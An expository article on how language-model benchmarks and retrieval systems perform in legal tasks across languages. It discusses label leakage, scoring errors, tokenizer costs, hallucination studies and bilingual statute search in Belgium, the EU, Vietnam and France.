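LEXam contains 7,537 questions from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. GPT-5 scored highest on the essay questions, with 70 out of 100. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered about 52% of the 16-option multiple-choice questions correctly. Large, small and reasoning models all did better in English than in German, and the gap on the essays was widest for the small models.

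The English and German questions come from different exams, so this gap does not measure the effect of language. Fan and colleagues chose not to translate the questions because legal meaning can shift in translation. The models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law or general legal topics, and Swiss law courses in Zurich are presumably taught mostly in German. So a model that read German perfectly could still score lower on the German questions.

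The benchmark is better suited to comparing models, since they all face the same questions. It can also show whether the gap between the two sets changes from one model to the next. When Ioannou and colleagues moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash, the English lead grew from 8 to 23 percentage points on multiple choice but shrank from 0.94 to 0.52 points on the essays, which were scored on a five-point scale. The newer model also sometimes answered English essay questions in German, despite instructions to use English, probably because the questions contained German legal terms.

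SCALE, a benchmark by Stern and colleagues, covers only Switzerland. It draws on 638,000 court rulings, about half in German, 247,000 in French and 71,000 in Italian. The tasks include predicting whether a court will approve or dismiss a claim. The best model in 2023 scored only 48.4 out of 100 overall.

Using cases from one country removes the largest differences between legal systems, but the cases in each language still differ. Swiss cantons have their own laws and courts, and most of those courts work in one language, so the French cases come from different places than the German ones and may concern different disputes. The quality of the labels could also differ by language, because a program found the outcome of each case by searching the ruling for certain words. If its list left out a common Italian phrase for dismissing a claim, some Italian labels would be wrong, and every model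 would appear to be worse at Italian.

### Answers printed in the document

The clearest warning about such tests comes from *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), which gave models the same tasks on court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, in their original languages. The correct answers, or labels, come from the courts' own registries, which record details such as the type of court, the form of the document and the subject of the case. This provides thousands of labels with little effort, but the decision itself often contains the label, a problem researchers call label leakage. For example, a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, opens with the court's name, so a model can identify the court by copying it.

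Ovcharov measured it with a keyword scan that involves no AI model. The scan searches the first 1,500 characters of a decision and returns the longest listed label it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. One Dutch task is to tell a court judgment (*uitspraak*) from an advisory opinion (*conclusie*) by the office of the Procurator General at the Supreme Court. The scan got 96% right, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.

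Ovcharov checked whether the models relied on the same words by replacing the label names in the decisions with a neutral marker and repeating the test with nine models.

| Task | Always guessing the most common label | Keyword scan | Nine models, labels visible | Median change after masking | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 50% | 96% | 99–100% | −16 points | −48 points |
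| French court type | 33% | 84% | 99–100% | −1 point | −7 points |
| Polish document form | 33% | 66% | 67–74% | −8 points | −12 points |
| Czech document form | 50% | 56% | 58–96% | −16 points | −26 points |
| Lithuanian case type | 25% | 49% | 73–99% | −15 points | −27 points |
| French document form | 21% | 45% | 54–78% | −14 points | −30 points |

Eight of the nine models lost significant accuracy on most of the tasks. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5, stayed within one point of its original score on five tasks and lost 4 points on the Czech one. The scan could find visible labels for most of the French court types, but masking them hardly affected the models, which evidently identified the courts in other ways.

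Leakage can make a model appear to understand one language much better than another when it doesn't. With the labels visible, Qwen3 32B scored 99.8% on the Dutch document task and 67.1% on the Polish one. With the labels masked, it scored 52.3% in Dutch, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 57.1% in Polish.

Claude Sonnet 5 still had a 31-point gap after masking, but this isn't evidence of weak Polish either. The Polish task has three options instead of two, and it requires models to distinguish a judgment from a judgment with written reasons, which was difficult for all of them.

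The way registries label decisions also affected the scores. In the French document task, 21% of the decisions are labelled *autre* ("other"), and most of these are ordinary judgments of the Cour de cassation. The models got almost none of them right. Without those decisions, accuracy on the French task rises from 54–78% to 69–98%. The mix of courts matters too. Models were 13 points less accurate at naming the subject of Dutch appeal decisions than of first-instance ones, so a country with more appeals in its sample can score lower for reasons unrelated to language.

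### A scoring error that looked like a language gap

An earlier release of Multi-Legal-Bench reported that the models' accuracy on the Czech document task ranged from 0.3% to 74.8% without worked examples in the prompt. The correct range was 69.8% to 93.1%.

Ovcharov found the cause in the scoring program. Its list of accepted answers had the Czech words without their accents, such as *usneseni* for a procedural resolution and *nalez* for a judgment on the merits. Five of the seven models wrote the words correctly, as *usnesení* and *nález*, and the program marked them wrong. This lowered measured accuracy by up to 90 points.

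An error like this is easy to mistake for a weakness in the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in both English and Czech, and writes accents in two-thirds of its Czech answers. The program will report 90% for English, which rarely uses accents, and 30% for Czech. Testing more documents won't help, because the program will keep making the same mistake. A significance test will only confirm that the gap is not due to chance.

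In the earlier release, average accuracy on the Czech task rose by 35.8 points when the prompt included three worked examples, so Ovcharov concluded that models could not make sense of the Czech labels without examples. The examples had probably just shown the models the unaccented spelling. With correct scoring, the examples lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Ovcharov withdrew the conclusion and the claim that one model was clearly the best at the task.

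The corrected scores still have a smaller problem of this kind, because the program reads only the first line of each answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more than one line in 370 of its 666 Czech answers but in almost none of its answers on the two French tasks in the table, so its 58% in Czech partly reflects the layout of its answers.

Citations are even more prone to such errors because they can be written in many ways. Ovcharov asked seven models to list the legal provisions cited in Polish decisions and scored the lists from 0 to 100. Scores were between 1 and 5 when the program required an exact match with the registry's text. They were between 12 and 15 when it compared only the article and the law, so the matching rule affected the scores more than the choice of model did.

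In bilingual jurisdictions, the same statute has two names and often two citation forms, which also complicates scoring. New Brunswick's revised statutes are cited as "RSNB" in English and "LRN-B" in French. A scoring program that recognized only the English form would count correct French citations as fabrications. The simplest safeguard is to have someone who reads the language check a sample of the answers the program marked wrong.

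### Tokens per word

Language gaps may also come from tokenizers, which split text into the tokens that a model processes. Tokenizers usually break words into more pieces in languages that are rarer in the training data. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. At a fertility of 2, a 1,000-word judgment becomes about 2,000 tokens.

Ovcharov measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on 100 court decisions per language. French had the lowest, at 1.70 to 1.99 depending on the tokenizer, and Lithuanian the highest, at 2.97 to 3.62. Since AI companies charge by the token, a Lithuanian text costs almost twice as much to process as a French text with the same number of words. The difference for texts with the same content is probably smaller, because Lithuanian has no articles and often uses a word ending where French needs a separate word.

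Fertility had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07). This is weak evidence, because the models shared only four tokenizers and the accuracy scores are subject to all the leakage and labeling problems described above. Fertility is a good guide to cost, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how reliable a model will be in French or Welsh.

### Hallucination rates outside law

Research on general knowledge comes closer to measuring fabrication, because models write free text and researchers check it for false statements. The largest such study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), covered 30 languages and 11 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered more than 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles.

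No team could check that many answers by hand, so ul Islam and colleagues trained another model to flag false passages. They then corrected for its mistakes:

*hallucination rate = (flagged tokens × precision) ÷ (recall × all tokens)*

A detector's precision is the share of the tokens it flags that are false, and its recall is the share of all false tokens that it flags. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. About 600 of the flagged tokens are false, and they make up three-quarters of all the false tokens, so about 800 of the 10,000 tokens, or 8%, are false.

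Across the 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between these rates and either the number of Wikipedia articles in a language or its share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages often used for training. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, and those answers contained more false tokens in total but not a higher proportion of them.

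These results are least certain for the languages with the least text. The researchers had human annotations for only five languages, all with plenty of text (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish). For the other 25, they estimated the detector's precision and recall from errors that GPT-4 had inserted on purpose. If the detector catches only half as many of the real errors in Sindhi as estimated, the true rate is closer to 12%. The questions also came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi and Hebrew questions covered different topics. And the rate counts only false statements, so a short answer that leaves out most of what the user needs can score well.

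Two other studies suggest the opposite. In Thoresen and Smart's four-language test, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, made at least one false statement in up to 60% of its answers, with the highest rate in Icelandic. Because the test covered so few languages, Icelandic has a lot of influence on the result. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models write biographies in 19 languages and also found differences between high- and low-resource languages.

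The method of counting is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Thoresen and Smart counted answers with at least one error, which penalizes long answers. If their models also wrote more in English than in Icelandic, this would have made English look worse. Differences in languages, questions and detectors could all contribute. For now, a small amount of training text in a language is a reason to test a model in that language, but not a substitute for testing it.

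### Translated tests and native tests

Translating questions is the surest way to give every language the same ones. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used translation to ask the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, covering 14 subjects, including law. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.5% in English, 81.3% in French and 58.6% in Wolof, a West African language. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8%, 75.7% and 43.2%, respectively. With so many identical questions, chance can't explain the Wolof gap. Whether French scores are higher or lower than English scores depends on the model.

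A translated test is a poor measure of how well a model knows a jurisdiction's law when the questions are about law from elsewhere. The law questions in MMLU, the older English test behind this one, are mostly about the United States, as Fan and colleagues note. A French version can show whether a model can discuss American law in French, but not whether it knows New Brunswick tenancy law. Some legal terms also have no exact equivalent. In English law, each side must give "consideration" to make a contract binding. French law has no such requirement, so a question about it may become confusing or trivial in translation.

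Translation errors can also lower the scores of some languages more than others. Xuan and colleagues had a language model translate the questions and then asked professional translators to rate a sample in 15 languages. Only the translation of the law questions into Yoruba was bad enough to need completely redoing.

Native tests such as LEXam and Multi-Legal-Bench avoid these problems by using questions and documents from the legal system itself. A law firm in Warsaw would learn more from the Polish decisions than from a translated American exam. But it could not tell from the results whether a model is better at Dutch than at Polish, because the courts, labels and questions all change with the language.

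Using laws with several official versions avoids this choice, since the legislature has already supplied the text in each language. The topic test by Ioannou and colleagues includes EU laws of this kind, and scores on them differed by only 0.03 between the best and worst languages. However, no score was above 0.21, so the test was probably too hard to reveal much of a gap. Ovcharov proposes using decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which publishes in German, French and Italian, to compare languages within one legal system, and decisions from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to compare legal systems within one language. Researchers could also compare languages using New Brunswick's statutes, by pairing the English and French versions of the same section with a question in each language.

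## Finding the same statute in two languages

Belgium publishes most of its legislation in both French and Dutch, so researchers can ask the same question in each language and check whether a search tool finds the same article. Every RAG answer depends on what the search finds. Search tools mostly rank documents by matching words, comparing meanings, or both, and each approach can work less well in one language than in another.

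### Matching words

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that is still in wide use, gives an article points for containing the words of the question. Louis, van Dijck and Spanakis (2024), in *Know When to Fuse*, state it for a collection of law articles. Split into two parts, it looks like this:

*score(q, a) = sum, over each word t in q, of rarity(t) × frequency(t, a)*

*rarity(t) = log[(N − df + 0.5) ÷ (df + 0.5)]*

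*frequency(t, a) = tf × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length of a ÷ average length)]*

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the article, *N* is the number of articles in the collection, *df* is the number of articles that contain the word *t*, and *tf* is the number of times *t* appears in *a*. The constants *k₁* and *b* control how much repetition and article length matter.

Rare words count for more than common ones. In a collection of 22,417 articles, a word that appears in 50 of them has a weight of 6.1, compared with 1.2 for a word that appears in 5,000. Repeating a word within an article also counts, but each repetition adds less than the one before. With the constants that Louis and colleagues used for Belgian law (*k₁* = 2.5 and *b* = 0.2), ten occurrences in an article of average length count only 2.8 times as much as one.

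BM25 needs no training, so a shortage of text in a language does not harm it directly. But it does not match synonyms or different forms of the same word. This is a particular problem in Dutch, which writes compound nouns as single words. Hakari-Bench's *NanoMTEB-Dutch / b_bsardnl*, the documentation for a Dutch search test, quotes a question from someone who rents a caravan at a campsite all year and wants to know which rules apply to the *huurcontract* (rental contract) in Brussels. The relevant article uses the word *huurovereenkomsten* (rental agreements). Both words begin with *huur*, meaning rent, but BM25 treats them as unrelated. A French speaker might write *contrat de bail*, and *bail* could match on its own.

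Software can split compounds into their parts. Monz and de Rijke, in *Shallow Morphological Analysis in Monolingual Information Retrieval for Dutch, German and Italian*, examined 535 Dutch nouns and found that 23% were compounds. They reduced words to their stems and added the parts of each compound to the questions and documents. This improved Dutch search results by as much as 69% and German results by around 25%. The experiments date from 2001 and did not use statutes, so the gain may differ for legal search. Braschler (2004), in *How Effective is Stemming and Decompounding*, notes that a search may miss relevant documents when the user types only part of a compound or replaces it with a phrase. People without legal training probably do this often.

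Inflection causes similar mismatches. The plural of the French *bail* (lease) is *baux*. Irish changes the beginnings of words as well as the ends, so *cúirt* (court) can also appear as *chúirt* or *gcúirt*. Unless the search tool converts these forms to a common one, BM25 counts each as a separate word.

### Comparing meanings

The numbers in an embedding form a vector. The search tool ranks the articles by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors of the question and the article point in the same direction:

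*cos(q, a) = (q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + … + qₙaₙ) ÷ (length of q × length of a)*

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

Developers train the model on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and the passage that answers it. Each training step moves the vectors of a matching pair closer together and pushes the vectors of other texts away. With enough examples, the vectors for *huurcontract* and *huurovereenkomst* end up near each other even though the words are spelled differently.

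The model has to learn these connections from text, so it may learn them badly in a language with little text available. Some embedding models also read no more than 512 tokens at a time. At the rates Ovcharov measured on court decisions, 512 tokens would cover about 280 words of French but only about 155 words of Lithuanian. The tool has to split a longer article into pieces or ignore the end, and this will happen more often in Lithuanian.

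Both methods depend on accurate text of the law. If software misreads a key term while converting a scanned page to text, BM25 cannot match the term, and an embedding model receives a word that may not have appeared in its training data.

### Belgian law in French and Dutch

*Bilingual BSARD* (Lotfi, Banar and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether search tools find the same statute equally well in two languages. Lotfi and colleagues collected 22,417 articles in matching French and Dutch versions from the Belgian government's legal database. The 1,108 questions came from emails that Belgian citizens sent to a French-language legal advice organization, and mostly concern family, housing, money and justice. Legal experts had already listed the relevant articles for each question, typically two. Lotfi and colleagues used 886 questions for training and 222 for testing.

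The main measure was recall@100, the share of a question's relevant articles that appear among the first 100 results, averaged over all questions. Another measure, nDCG@10, covers only the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant articles near the top. The best possible ranking scores 100.

| Search method | Recall@100, French | Recall@100, Dutch | nDCG@10, French | nDCG@10, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
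| BM25 | 51.8 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | 77.7 | 73.1 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 75.5 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 36.8 |
| Best fine-tuned model in each language | 78.2 | 75.1 | 46.7 | 44.8 |

The last row shows small models that Lotfi and colleagues trained further on the Belgian questions, FlauBERT in French and RobBERT-2023 in Dutch.

The size of the gap between the two languages depends on how many results one looks at. BM25 has by far the largest gap in recall@100, at nearly 12 points, but its first ten results are about equally poor in both languages. OpenAI's model has equal recall@100 in both languages but ranks better in French near the top of the list. A lawyer who reads through 100 results would notice the BM25 gap, while a chatbot that passes ten articles to a language model would be more affected by the gap in OpenAI's model.

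With 222 questions, differences of 3 to 5 points could be due to chance, but a difference of 12 probably isn't. The wider results suggest a small advantage for French. Lotfi and colleagues tested 14 modern embedding models that had no training on Belgian law. Average recall@100 was 56.8 in French and 56.0 in Dutch, and nine of the 14 models did better in French.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Dadas, Poświata and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages*, ran ten embedding models with fewer than a billion parameters on the same test. Eight of them scored higher in French, and the average nDCG@10 was 31.1 in French and 28.3 in Dutch. One model that did very badly in Dutch accounts for a third of that difference.

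Lotfi and colleagues suggest that training data may explain part of the French advantage. The original Dutch RobBERT was trained on 39 GB of text, while the French models CamemBERT and FlauBERT were trained on 138 GB and 71 GB. The amount of text can't be the only factor, because FlauBERT scored slightly higher than CamemBERT with about half as much training text.

GPT-4o translated the Dutch questions from French, which could also have affected the scores. A native speaker checked a random sample of 100 and found two with legally inaccurate wording and six with minor faults, such as an overly literal translation. If BM25 had failed completely on 8% of the Dutch questions because of such faults, its recall would have dropped by about 4 points, so these errors can't explain the whole 12-point gap.

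Translation could also have made the Dutch questions easier. The prompt to GPT-4o included a relevant article to help with legal terminology. If the article was in Dutch, GPT-4o may have borrowed words from it that an ordinary Dutch speaker would not have used, which would have made the article easier for BM25 to find. Only questions that Dutch speakers wrote themselves could show which effect was stronger.

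Such questions would also need a different collection. This one contains federal, Walloon and Brussels codes as they stood in May 2021, but none of the codes specific to Flanders, where most Dutch-speaking Belgians live. A tenant in Ghent would need the Flemish rules on residential leases, so the results are little evidence of how well a search tool would serve that person.

Lotfi and colleagues also searched the two languages separately, whereas a real database may hold both versions of each article together. A tool's first ten results could then be the French and Dutch texts of the same five articles. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for testing multilingual search, distinguishes ordinary recall, which counts every language version as relevant, from "Lang-Recall", which counts only the version in the language of the query. A tool can score well on ordinary recall and still fail to show Dutch speakers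 the Dutch text.

### EU law in Irish, Maltese and the Baltic languages

French and Dutch have plenty of training text. In *LEMUR*, Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues (2026) tested languages with much less. They collected 24,953 PDFs of EU environmental legislation from 1961 to 2025 and split each document in two. The search tool was given the opening block, which states the type of act, the date and the subject, as a query and had to find the rest of the same document. A question from the public would be harder to match because the opening block already uses official vocabulary.

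The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the right document ranked first. The smaller search covered only the test documents in that language, and the larger one covered all of them. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues do not name the embedding model that produced these figures.

| Language | Smaller search, before fine-tuning | Smaller search, after | Larger search, before | Larger search, after |
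|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 39.5% | 69.8% | 23.3% | 34.9% |
| Lithuanian | 65.5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Finnish | 69.8% | 80.5% | 53.5% | 64.7% |
| Estonian | 78.1% | 89.1% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Dutch | 79.6% | 85.0% | 55.3% | 66.4% |
| Swedish | 81.2% | 89.2% | 61.0% | 69.0% |

Irish was far behind twelve other languages, which scored between 72% and 79% in the smaller search before fine-tuning. The Irish test was very small, though. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues do not give its size, but every Irish score is a multiple of 1/43, which suggests 43 queries, compared with 192 for Latvian and 227 for English. The number of correct Irish answers therefore rose from 17 to 30. With so few queries, the true accuracy before fine-tuning could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%, all below the Lithuanian score, and the true accuracy after it could be from about 55% to 81%.

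Fine-tuning seems to bring Irish close to the other languages in the smaller search. But in the larger search, Irish reached only 35%, while the other 17 languages reached 60% to 73%. Irish should have had an advantage, since its whole collection probably contains little more than 200 documents, about a fifth as many as most of the others.

Poor text conversion does not seem to be the cause. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues compared each converted PDF with the official web version using the cosine similarity of their word counts. A score of 1 means every word appears in the same proportion in both.

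| Language | Text-conversion score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.97 |
| French | 0.96 |
| Irish | 0.96 |
| Latvian | 0.91 |
| Lithuanian | 0.91 |
| Estonian | 0.90 |
| Maltese | 0.80 |

Search results were worst for Irish, even though Irish text converted almost as well as English. The search tool also found Estonian documents more often than Lithuanian ones, although the Estonian text converted less well. The embedding model was probably trained on little Irish text. Languages added to EU legislation later also have fewer of the older acts, so the Irish documents were a different mix and may have been harder to tell apart.

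The conversion score could miss the errors that matter most for search. Common words dominate the score because they have the highest counts, so a misread technical term that appears twice barely changes it. But BM25 gives most weight to rare terms. The queries also came from the same converted PDFs as the documents. If the software misread a Maltese letter the same way throughout, the query and the document would still match, but a user who typed the word correctly might find nothing.

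For Maltese search, Baba Ahmadi and colleagues give the results as charts. They report that baseline performance in Maltese and Latvian was much lower than in English, German and French, and that fine-tuning brought it to comparable levels. The Latvian scores are available for each of the three models they tested:

| Embedding model | English before | Latvian before | English after | Latvian after |
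|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Multilingual | 81% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85% | 60% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 77% | 96% | 89% |

These are top-1 scores in the smaller search, after fine-tuning on each language. Latvian scores improved more than English scores with every model, but stayed 5 to 11 points behind. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B missed the right Latvian document 40% of the time, even though its English results were better than E5's.

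### Fine-tuning as a remedy

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a specific task. Lotfi and colleagues trained each model on batches of questions, each paired with a relevant article, and treated the other articles in the batch as wrong answers. Training took about five hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting Dutch model had only 125 million parameters, but it ranked articles better than either commercial model in Dutch (44.8 on nDCG@10, against 40.1 for voyage-3). It also beat OpenAI's model in French. An organization that runs a legal search tool may therefore help Dutch speakers more by fine-tuning a model than by switching to a more expensive general one.

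Getting the questions is harder. Legal experts had to match each one with the relevant articles, and the Dutch set exists only because the team translated a French one. A language with few lawyers and little demand may have neither experts to do the matching nor a team to translate an existing set.

Training data in a larger language can partly make up for this. When Baba Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned the three models only on English documents, Latvian accuracy rose by 9 to 14 points. With Qwen3-4B it reached 87.5%, one point below the result of training on Latvian. Training on both languages was less reliable. It helped E5 in English, but with Qwen3-4B it lowered Latvian accuracy to 75.5%, slightly worse than with no fine-tuning. Both Qwen models also scored 5 to 6 points lower in English than after training on English alone, although Baba Ahmadi and colleagues write that adding Latvian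 did not substantially harm English results.

Test scores can also overstate how well fine-tuned models work in use. In the comparison by Dadas and colleagues, two French models trained on Belgian law scored 57.2 and 63.1 on the French questions, while no other model scored above 37.1. Their training data came from an enlarged version of the same question collection, so they may have seen some of the test questions. Lotfi and colleagues trained one of the same base models, CamemBERT, without the test questions, and it scored 44.3.

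Users also ask about topics that the training questions did not cover. In tests on *LexCLiPR*, a dataset for finding paragraphs in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, fine-tuning on queries in a model's target language improved results but generalized poorly to unfamiliar legal concepts. A model trained on Belgian questions about rent and divorce might therefore do much worse on bankruptcy.

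Specialized models do not cover every language either. Dadas and colleagues had two French models trained on Belgian law but no Dutch one, and the best Dutch score was 33.1. The developer of *embed eulaw multi*, an embedding model for EU legislation, built it for five languages and has not evaluated it on the other 19 official EU languages.

Combining BM25 with embeddings is an alternative that needs no legal training data. Louis and colleagues tried this on 195 French questions about Belgian law. BM25 alone found 36.7% of the relevant articles in the first ten results, more than any single embedding model they tested without legal training. Adding two embedding models raised this to 40.7%. But after they trained the models on legal questions, combining them usually made results worse unless they carefully tuned the weight of each one.

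The same approach may help less in Dutch, where BM25 contributes less. Hakari-Bench tested a combined method on 200 of the Dutch questions and a reduced collection of 10,000 articles. The combined method scored 22.3 on nDCG@10, compared with 27.5 for the embedding model alone and 12.5 for BM25. The French and Dutch tests used different models and methods, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to language. They do suggest that developers shouldn't assume a setting chosen on French questions will work in Dutch. Splitting Dutch compounds before running BM25 is an obvious improvement to try.

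### From a missed article to a wrong answer

One of the Dutch test questions asks whether a person who challenges a decision by a social security institution has to pay the court costs. The answer is in Article 1017 of the Belgian Judicial Code. The losing party normally pays, but in most social security cases the institution pays even if it wins, unless the lawsuit was reckless or vexatious.

Suppose a chatbot's search returns Article 1022, which concerns the winning side's legal fees, instead of Article 1017. This mistake is plausible because the two articles share much of their vocabulary. The language model then receives a text about what the losing party owes that doesn't mention social security. It may write that the person will have to pay if the challenge fails, and cite Article 1022. Because that article exists and concerns court costs, the citation would look sound to anyone who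 did not know about the exception. Someone living on disability benefits might then decide not to challenge the decision.

The model could avoid this error by supplying the exception from its training or by replying that the retrieved text does not answer the question. Neither is dependable, because models reproduce obscure rules less well than famous ones and often answer when they should abstain.

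In these tests, the first ten search results often included no relevant article. With the embedding model that Hakari-Bench used, they contained at least one for 53.5% of the Dutch questions. With BM25, the figure was 29.5%. A chatbot that relied on those ten results would have had no relevant article for the remaining questions. These search methods are fairly simple, and a commercial tool would probably do better.

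Finding the right article may not be enough. Article 1017 is long, and the exception comes after the general rule. Many tools split long articles into short passages and retrieve each one separately. Lotfi and colleagues did this with 200-token passages for models with short input limits. If the search returned only the first passage of Article 1017, the model might receive the general rule without the full exception and give the same wrong answer, this time citing the right article. A test that checks only whether the search found the right article would count that search as a success.

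## Asking in one language about law written in another

The search tests on Belgian and EU law paired each question with law in the same language. Many people do not have that option. Foreign investors in Vietnam need to consult a labour code written in Vietnamese, and a lawyer in Toronto may need a Quebec judgment that exists only in French. The system then has to cross from one language to the other at some point, and developers have three main options:

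- They can translate the question and search the law in its original language. This is cheap, but one badly translated term can send the search to the wrong article.
- They can translate the documents, so that users search and read in their own language. This costs much more, each amendment needs a new translation, and any mistake becomes part of the text the model answers from.
- They can search across languages directly, with an embedding model that gives an English question and a Vietnamese article similar vectors when they mean similar things. Nothing needs translating before the search, but the model still has to restate foreign law in the user's language.

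### English questions about Vietnamese and Taiwanese law

Nguyen, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law*, compared versions of these designs on 231 questions from two Vietnamese test sets. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions into English. The system searched 953 articles of the Labour Code and related rules using BGE-M3, a multilingual model that can rank texts by embeddings, by weighted word matches or by both. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, then answered each question from the top five articles.

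| Language of the question | Ranking method | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Both | 39.6% |
| English, translated into Vietnamese | Both | 39.4% |
| English, translated into Vietnamese | Embeddings | 39.4% |
| English | Embeddings | 35.8% |
| English | Both | 35.0% |
| English | Word matches | 3.2% |

Word matching found almost nothing, because an English question and a Vietnamese article share few words. Translating the question restored recall to the level of the original Vietnamese questions. Recall with direct search was about 4 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance with 231 questions.

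The test also favors translation. GPT-4o-mini translated each Vietnamese question into English and later back into Vietnamese, so the result may have been close to the original wording. An English speaker who didn't know the Vietnamese terms would probably write questions that are harder to translate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a cheaper version of document translation, in which GPT-4o-mini translated only the retrieved articles, not the whole collection, before Qwen3-8B wrote the answer. On an automatic quality score from 0 to 1, this raised the average by 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.027, so there may be no benefit. Two annotators with Vietnamese legal training rated answers to 27 of the questions. They gave answers based on the Vietnamese articles better marks for legal correctness, but preferred those based on translated articles when they ranked whole answers.

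The system also included a verifier, which split each answer into claims. A simple program checked whether each cited article was among the search results and whether the claim left out an obligation or exception in the article. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the article supported the claim. Qwen3-8B rewrote claims that contradicted their cited article or cited an article the search had not returned. For example, one answer gave the minimum wage during probation as 85% of the wage for the worker's old job. The rewrite corrected this to 85% of the wage for the job the worker does during probation, as the law states.

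The verifier raised the citation score by only 0.02 to 0.03 and produced no reliable gain on exceptions, procedures or legal conclusions. Nguyen and colleagues had instructed it not to change claims that missed an exception, because a rewrite might replace one distortion with another. Depending on the setup, between 14% and 46% of the rewritten answers scored worse than before. A verifier like this also can't detect a failed search, since an answer that accurately restates the wrong article will pass.

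An earlier test on Taiwanese law got better results from direct search than from translating the questions, but it used a different search method for each. *A Cross-Lingual Statutory Article Retrieval Dataset for Taiwan Legal Studies* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) pairs 92 questions from legal agencies' websites with English translations. When the English questions were translated into Chinese, BM25 found 18.8% of the relevant passages in the first ten results. BGE-M3 found 34.8% using the English questions directly. BM25 often does worse than a good embedding model even within a single language, so the result doesn't show that translating the questions was the problem.

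Wang and colleagues got better results by asking a language model to make up a statutory article that would answer the question, then searching for real articles that resembled it. With Taide, a model adapted to Taiwanese Chinese, recall rose to 45.5%. The invented article does no harm as long as the tool uses it only for searching and never shows it to the user.

### English questions about French law

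*Open French Law RAG*, a January 2025 case study from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, describes in more detail how such systems fail. Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti built a direct-search tool covering about 840,000 articles of French law. They put ten questions to GPT-4 and Llama 2 in English and in French, with and without search, and Queffelec, a French legal scholar, graded the 80 answers. They ran the tests in 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the types of error are still relevant.

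The tool gave the model four excerpts per question, and 114 of the 160 excerpts were irrelevant. For a question about the principles of environmental law, it returned a decree about wine and an order about an exam for the forensic police. The language difference did not cause every irrelevant result. When the researchers asked in English whether a new campsite needs an impact study, the search found a relevant article of the Tourism Code, but the same question in French returned articles on sanitation.

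Search reduced the number of answers containing invented material from 23 of 40 to 13. It increased completely accurate answers from two to six, but also increased inaccurate ones from three to seven. Many mistakes concerned the scope of a rule. Llama 2 relied on a provision that applied only until the end of 2016 when asked in English whether it is legal to build a house within a kilometer of the coast. When asked the same question in French, it used a rule about lakes without saying that the rule was about lakes. Someone who can't read French would have trouble noticing such errors, even with a link to the cited article.

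Mukk and colleagues report that performance was slightly better in English than in French, and that the difference was smaller with search. Their test had ten questions, which is too few to establish either finding.

### Translating into English and back

A tool may also switch languages when the user doesn't need it to. If a model works better in English, a developer can have the tool translate a French question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back into French.

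Knowles and colleagues tried this with their 104 Canadian questions, using the translator in Microsoft Word. They report that it narrowed the gap between French and English and call the first results promising. But for Granite, the best of the three models in French, the number of answers with an error rose by nine, while the number of complete, error-free answers rose by six. So 15 fewer answers were incomplete but free of errors, a group that includes refusals. Granite seems to have given definite answers more often.

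Part of this change may come from the grading. Two or three people graded each direct French answer about vaccination, but only one person graded each translated answer. A label needed a majority, so at least two graders had to agree on a direct answer, while one grader's opinion was enough for a translated one. Translated answers could therefore get more "correct" labels and more "error" labels even if they were no better or worse than the direct ones. The vaccination questions make up more than half of the set, so the Granite figures are uncertain.

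In their abstract, Knowles and colleagues warn that machine translation "may not always be an acceptable solution" but do not explain why. Granite's extra errors are one possible reason, since a public agency might prefer an incomplete answer to a wrong one. Knowles and colleagues also cite earlier research in which translating questions into English helped with lower-resource languages but not with French.

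A tool that works in English and translates its answer into French would also give the tenant in Moncton a machine translation of the tenancy rule instead of the legislature's French version.

### Which sources a model cites

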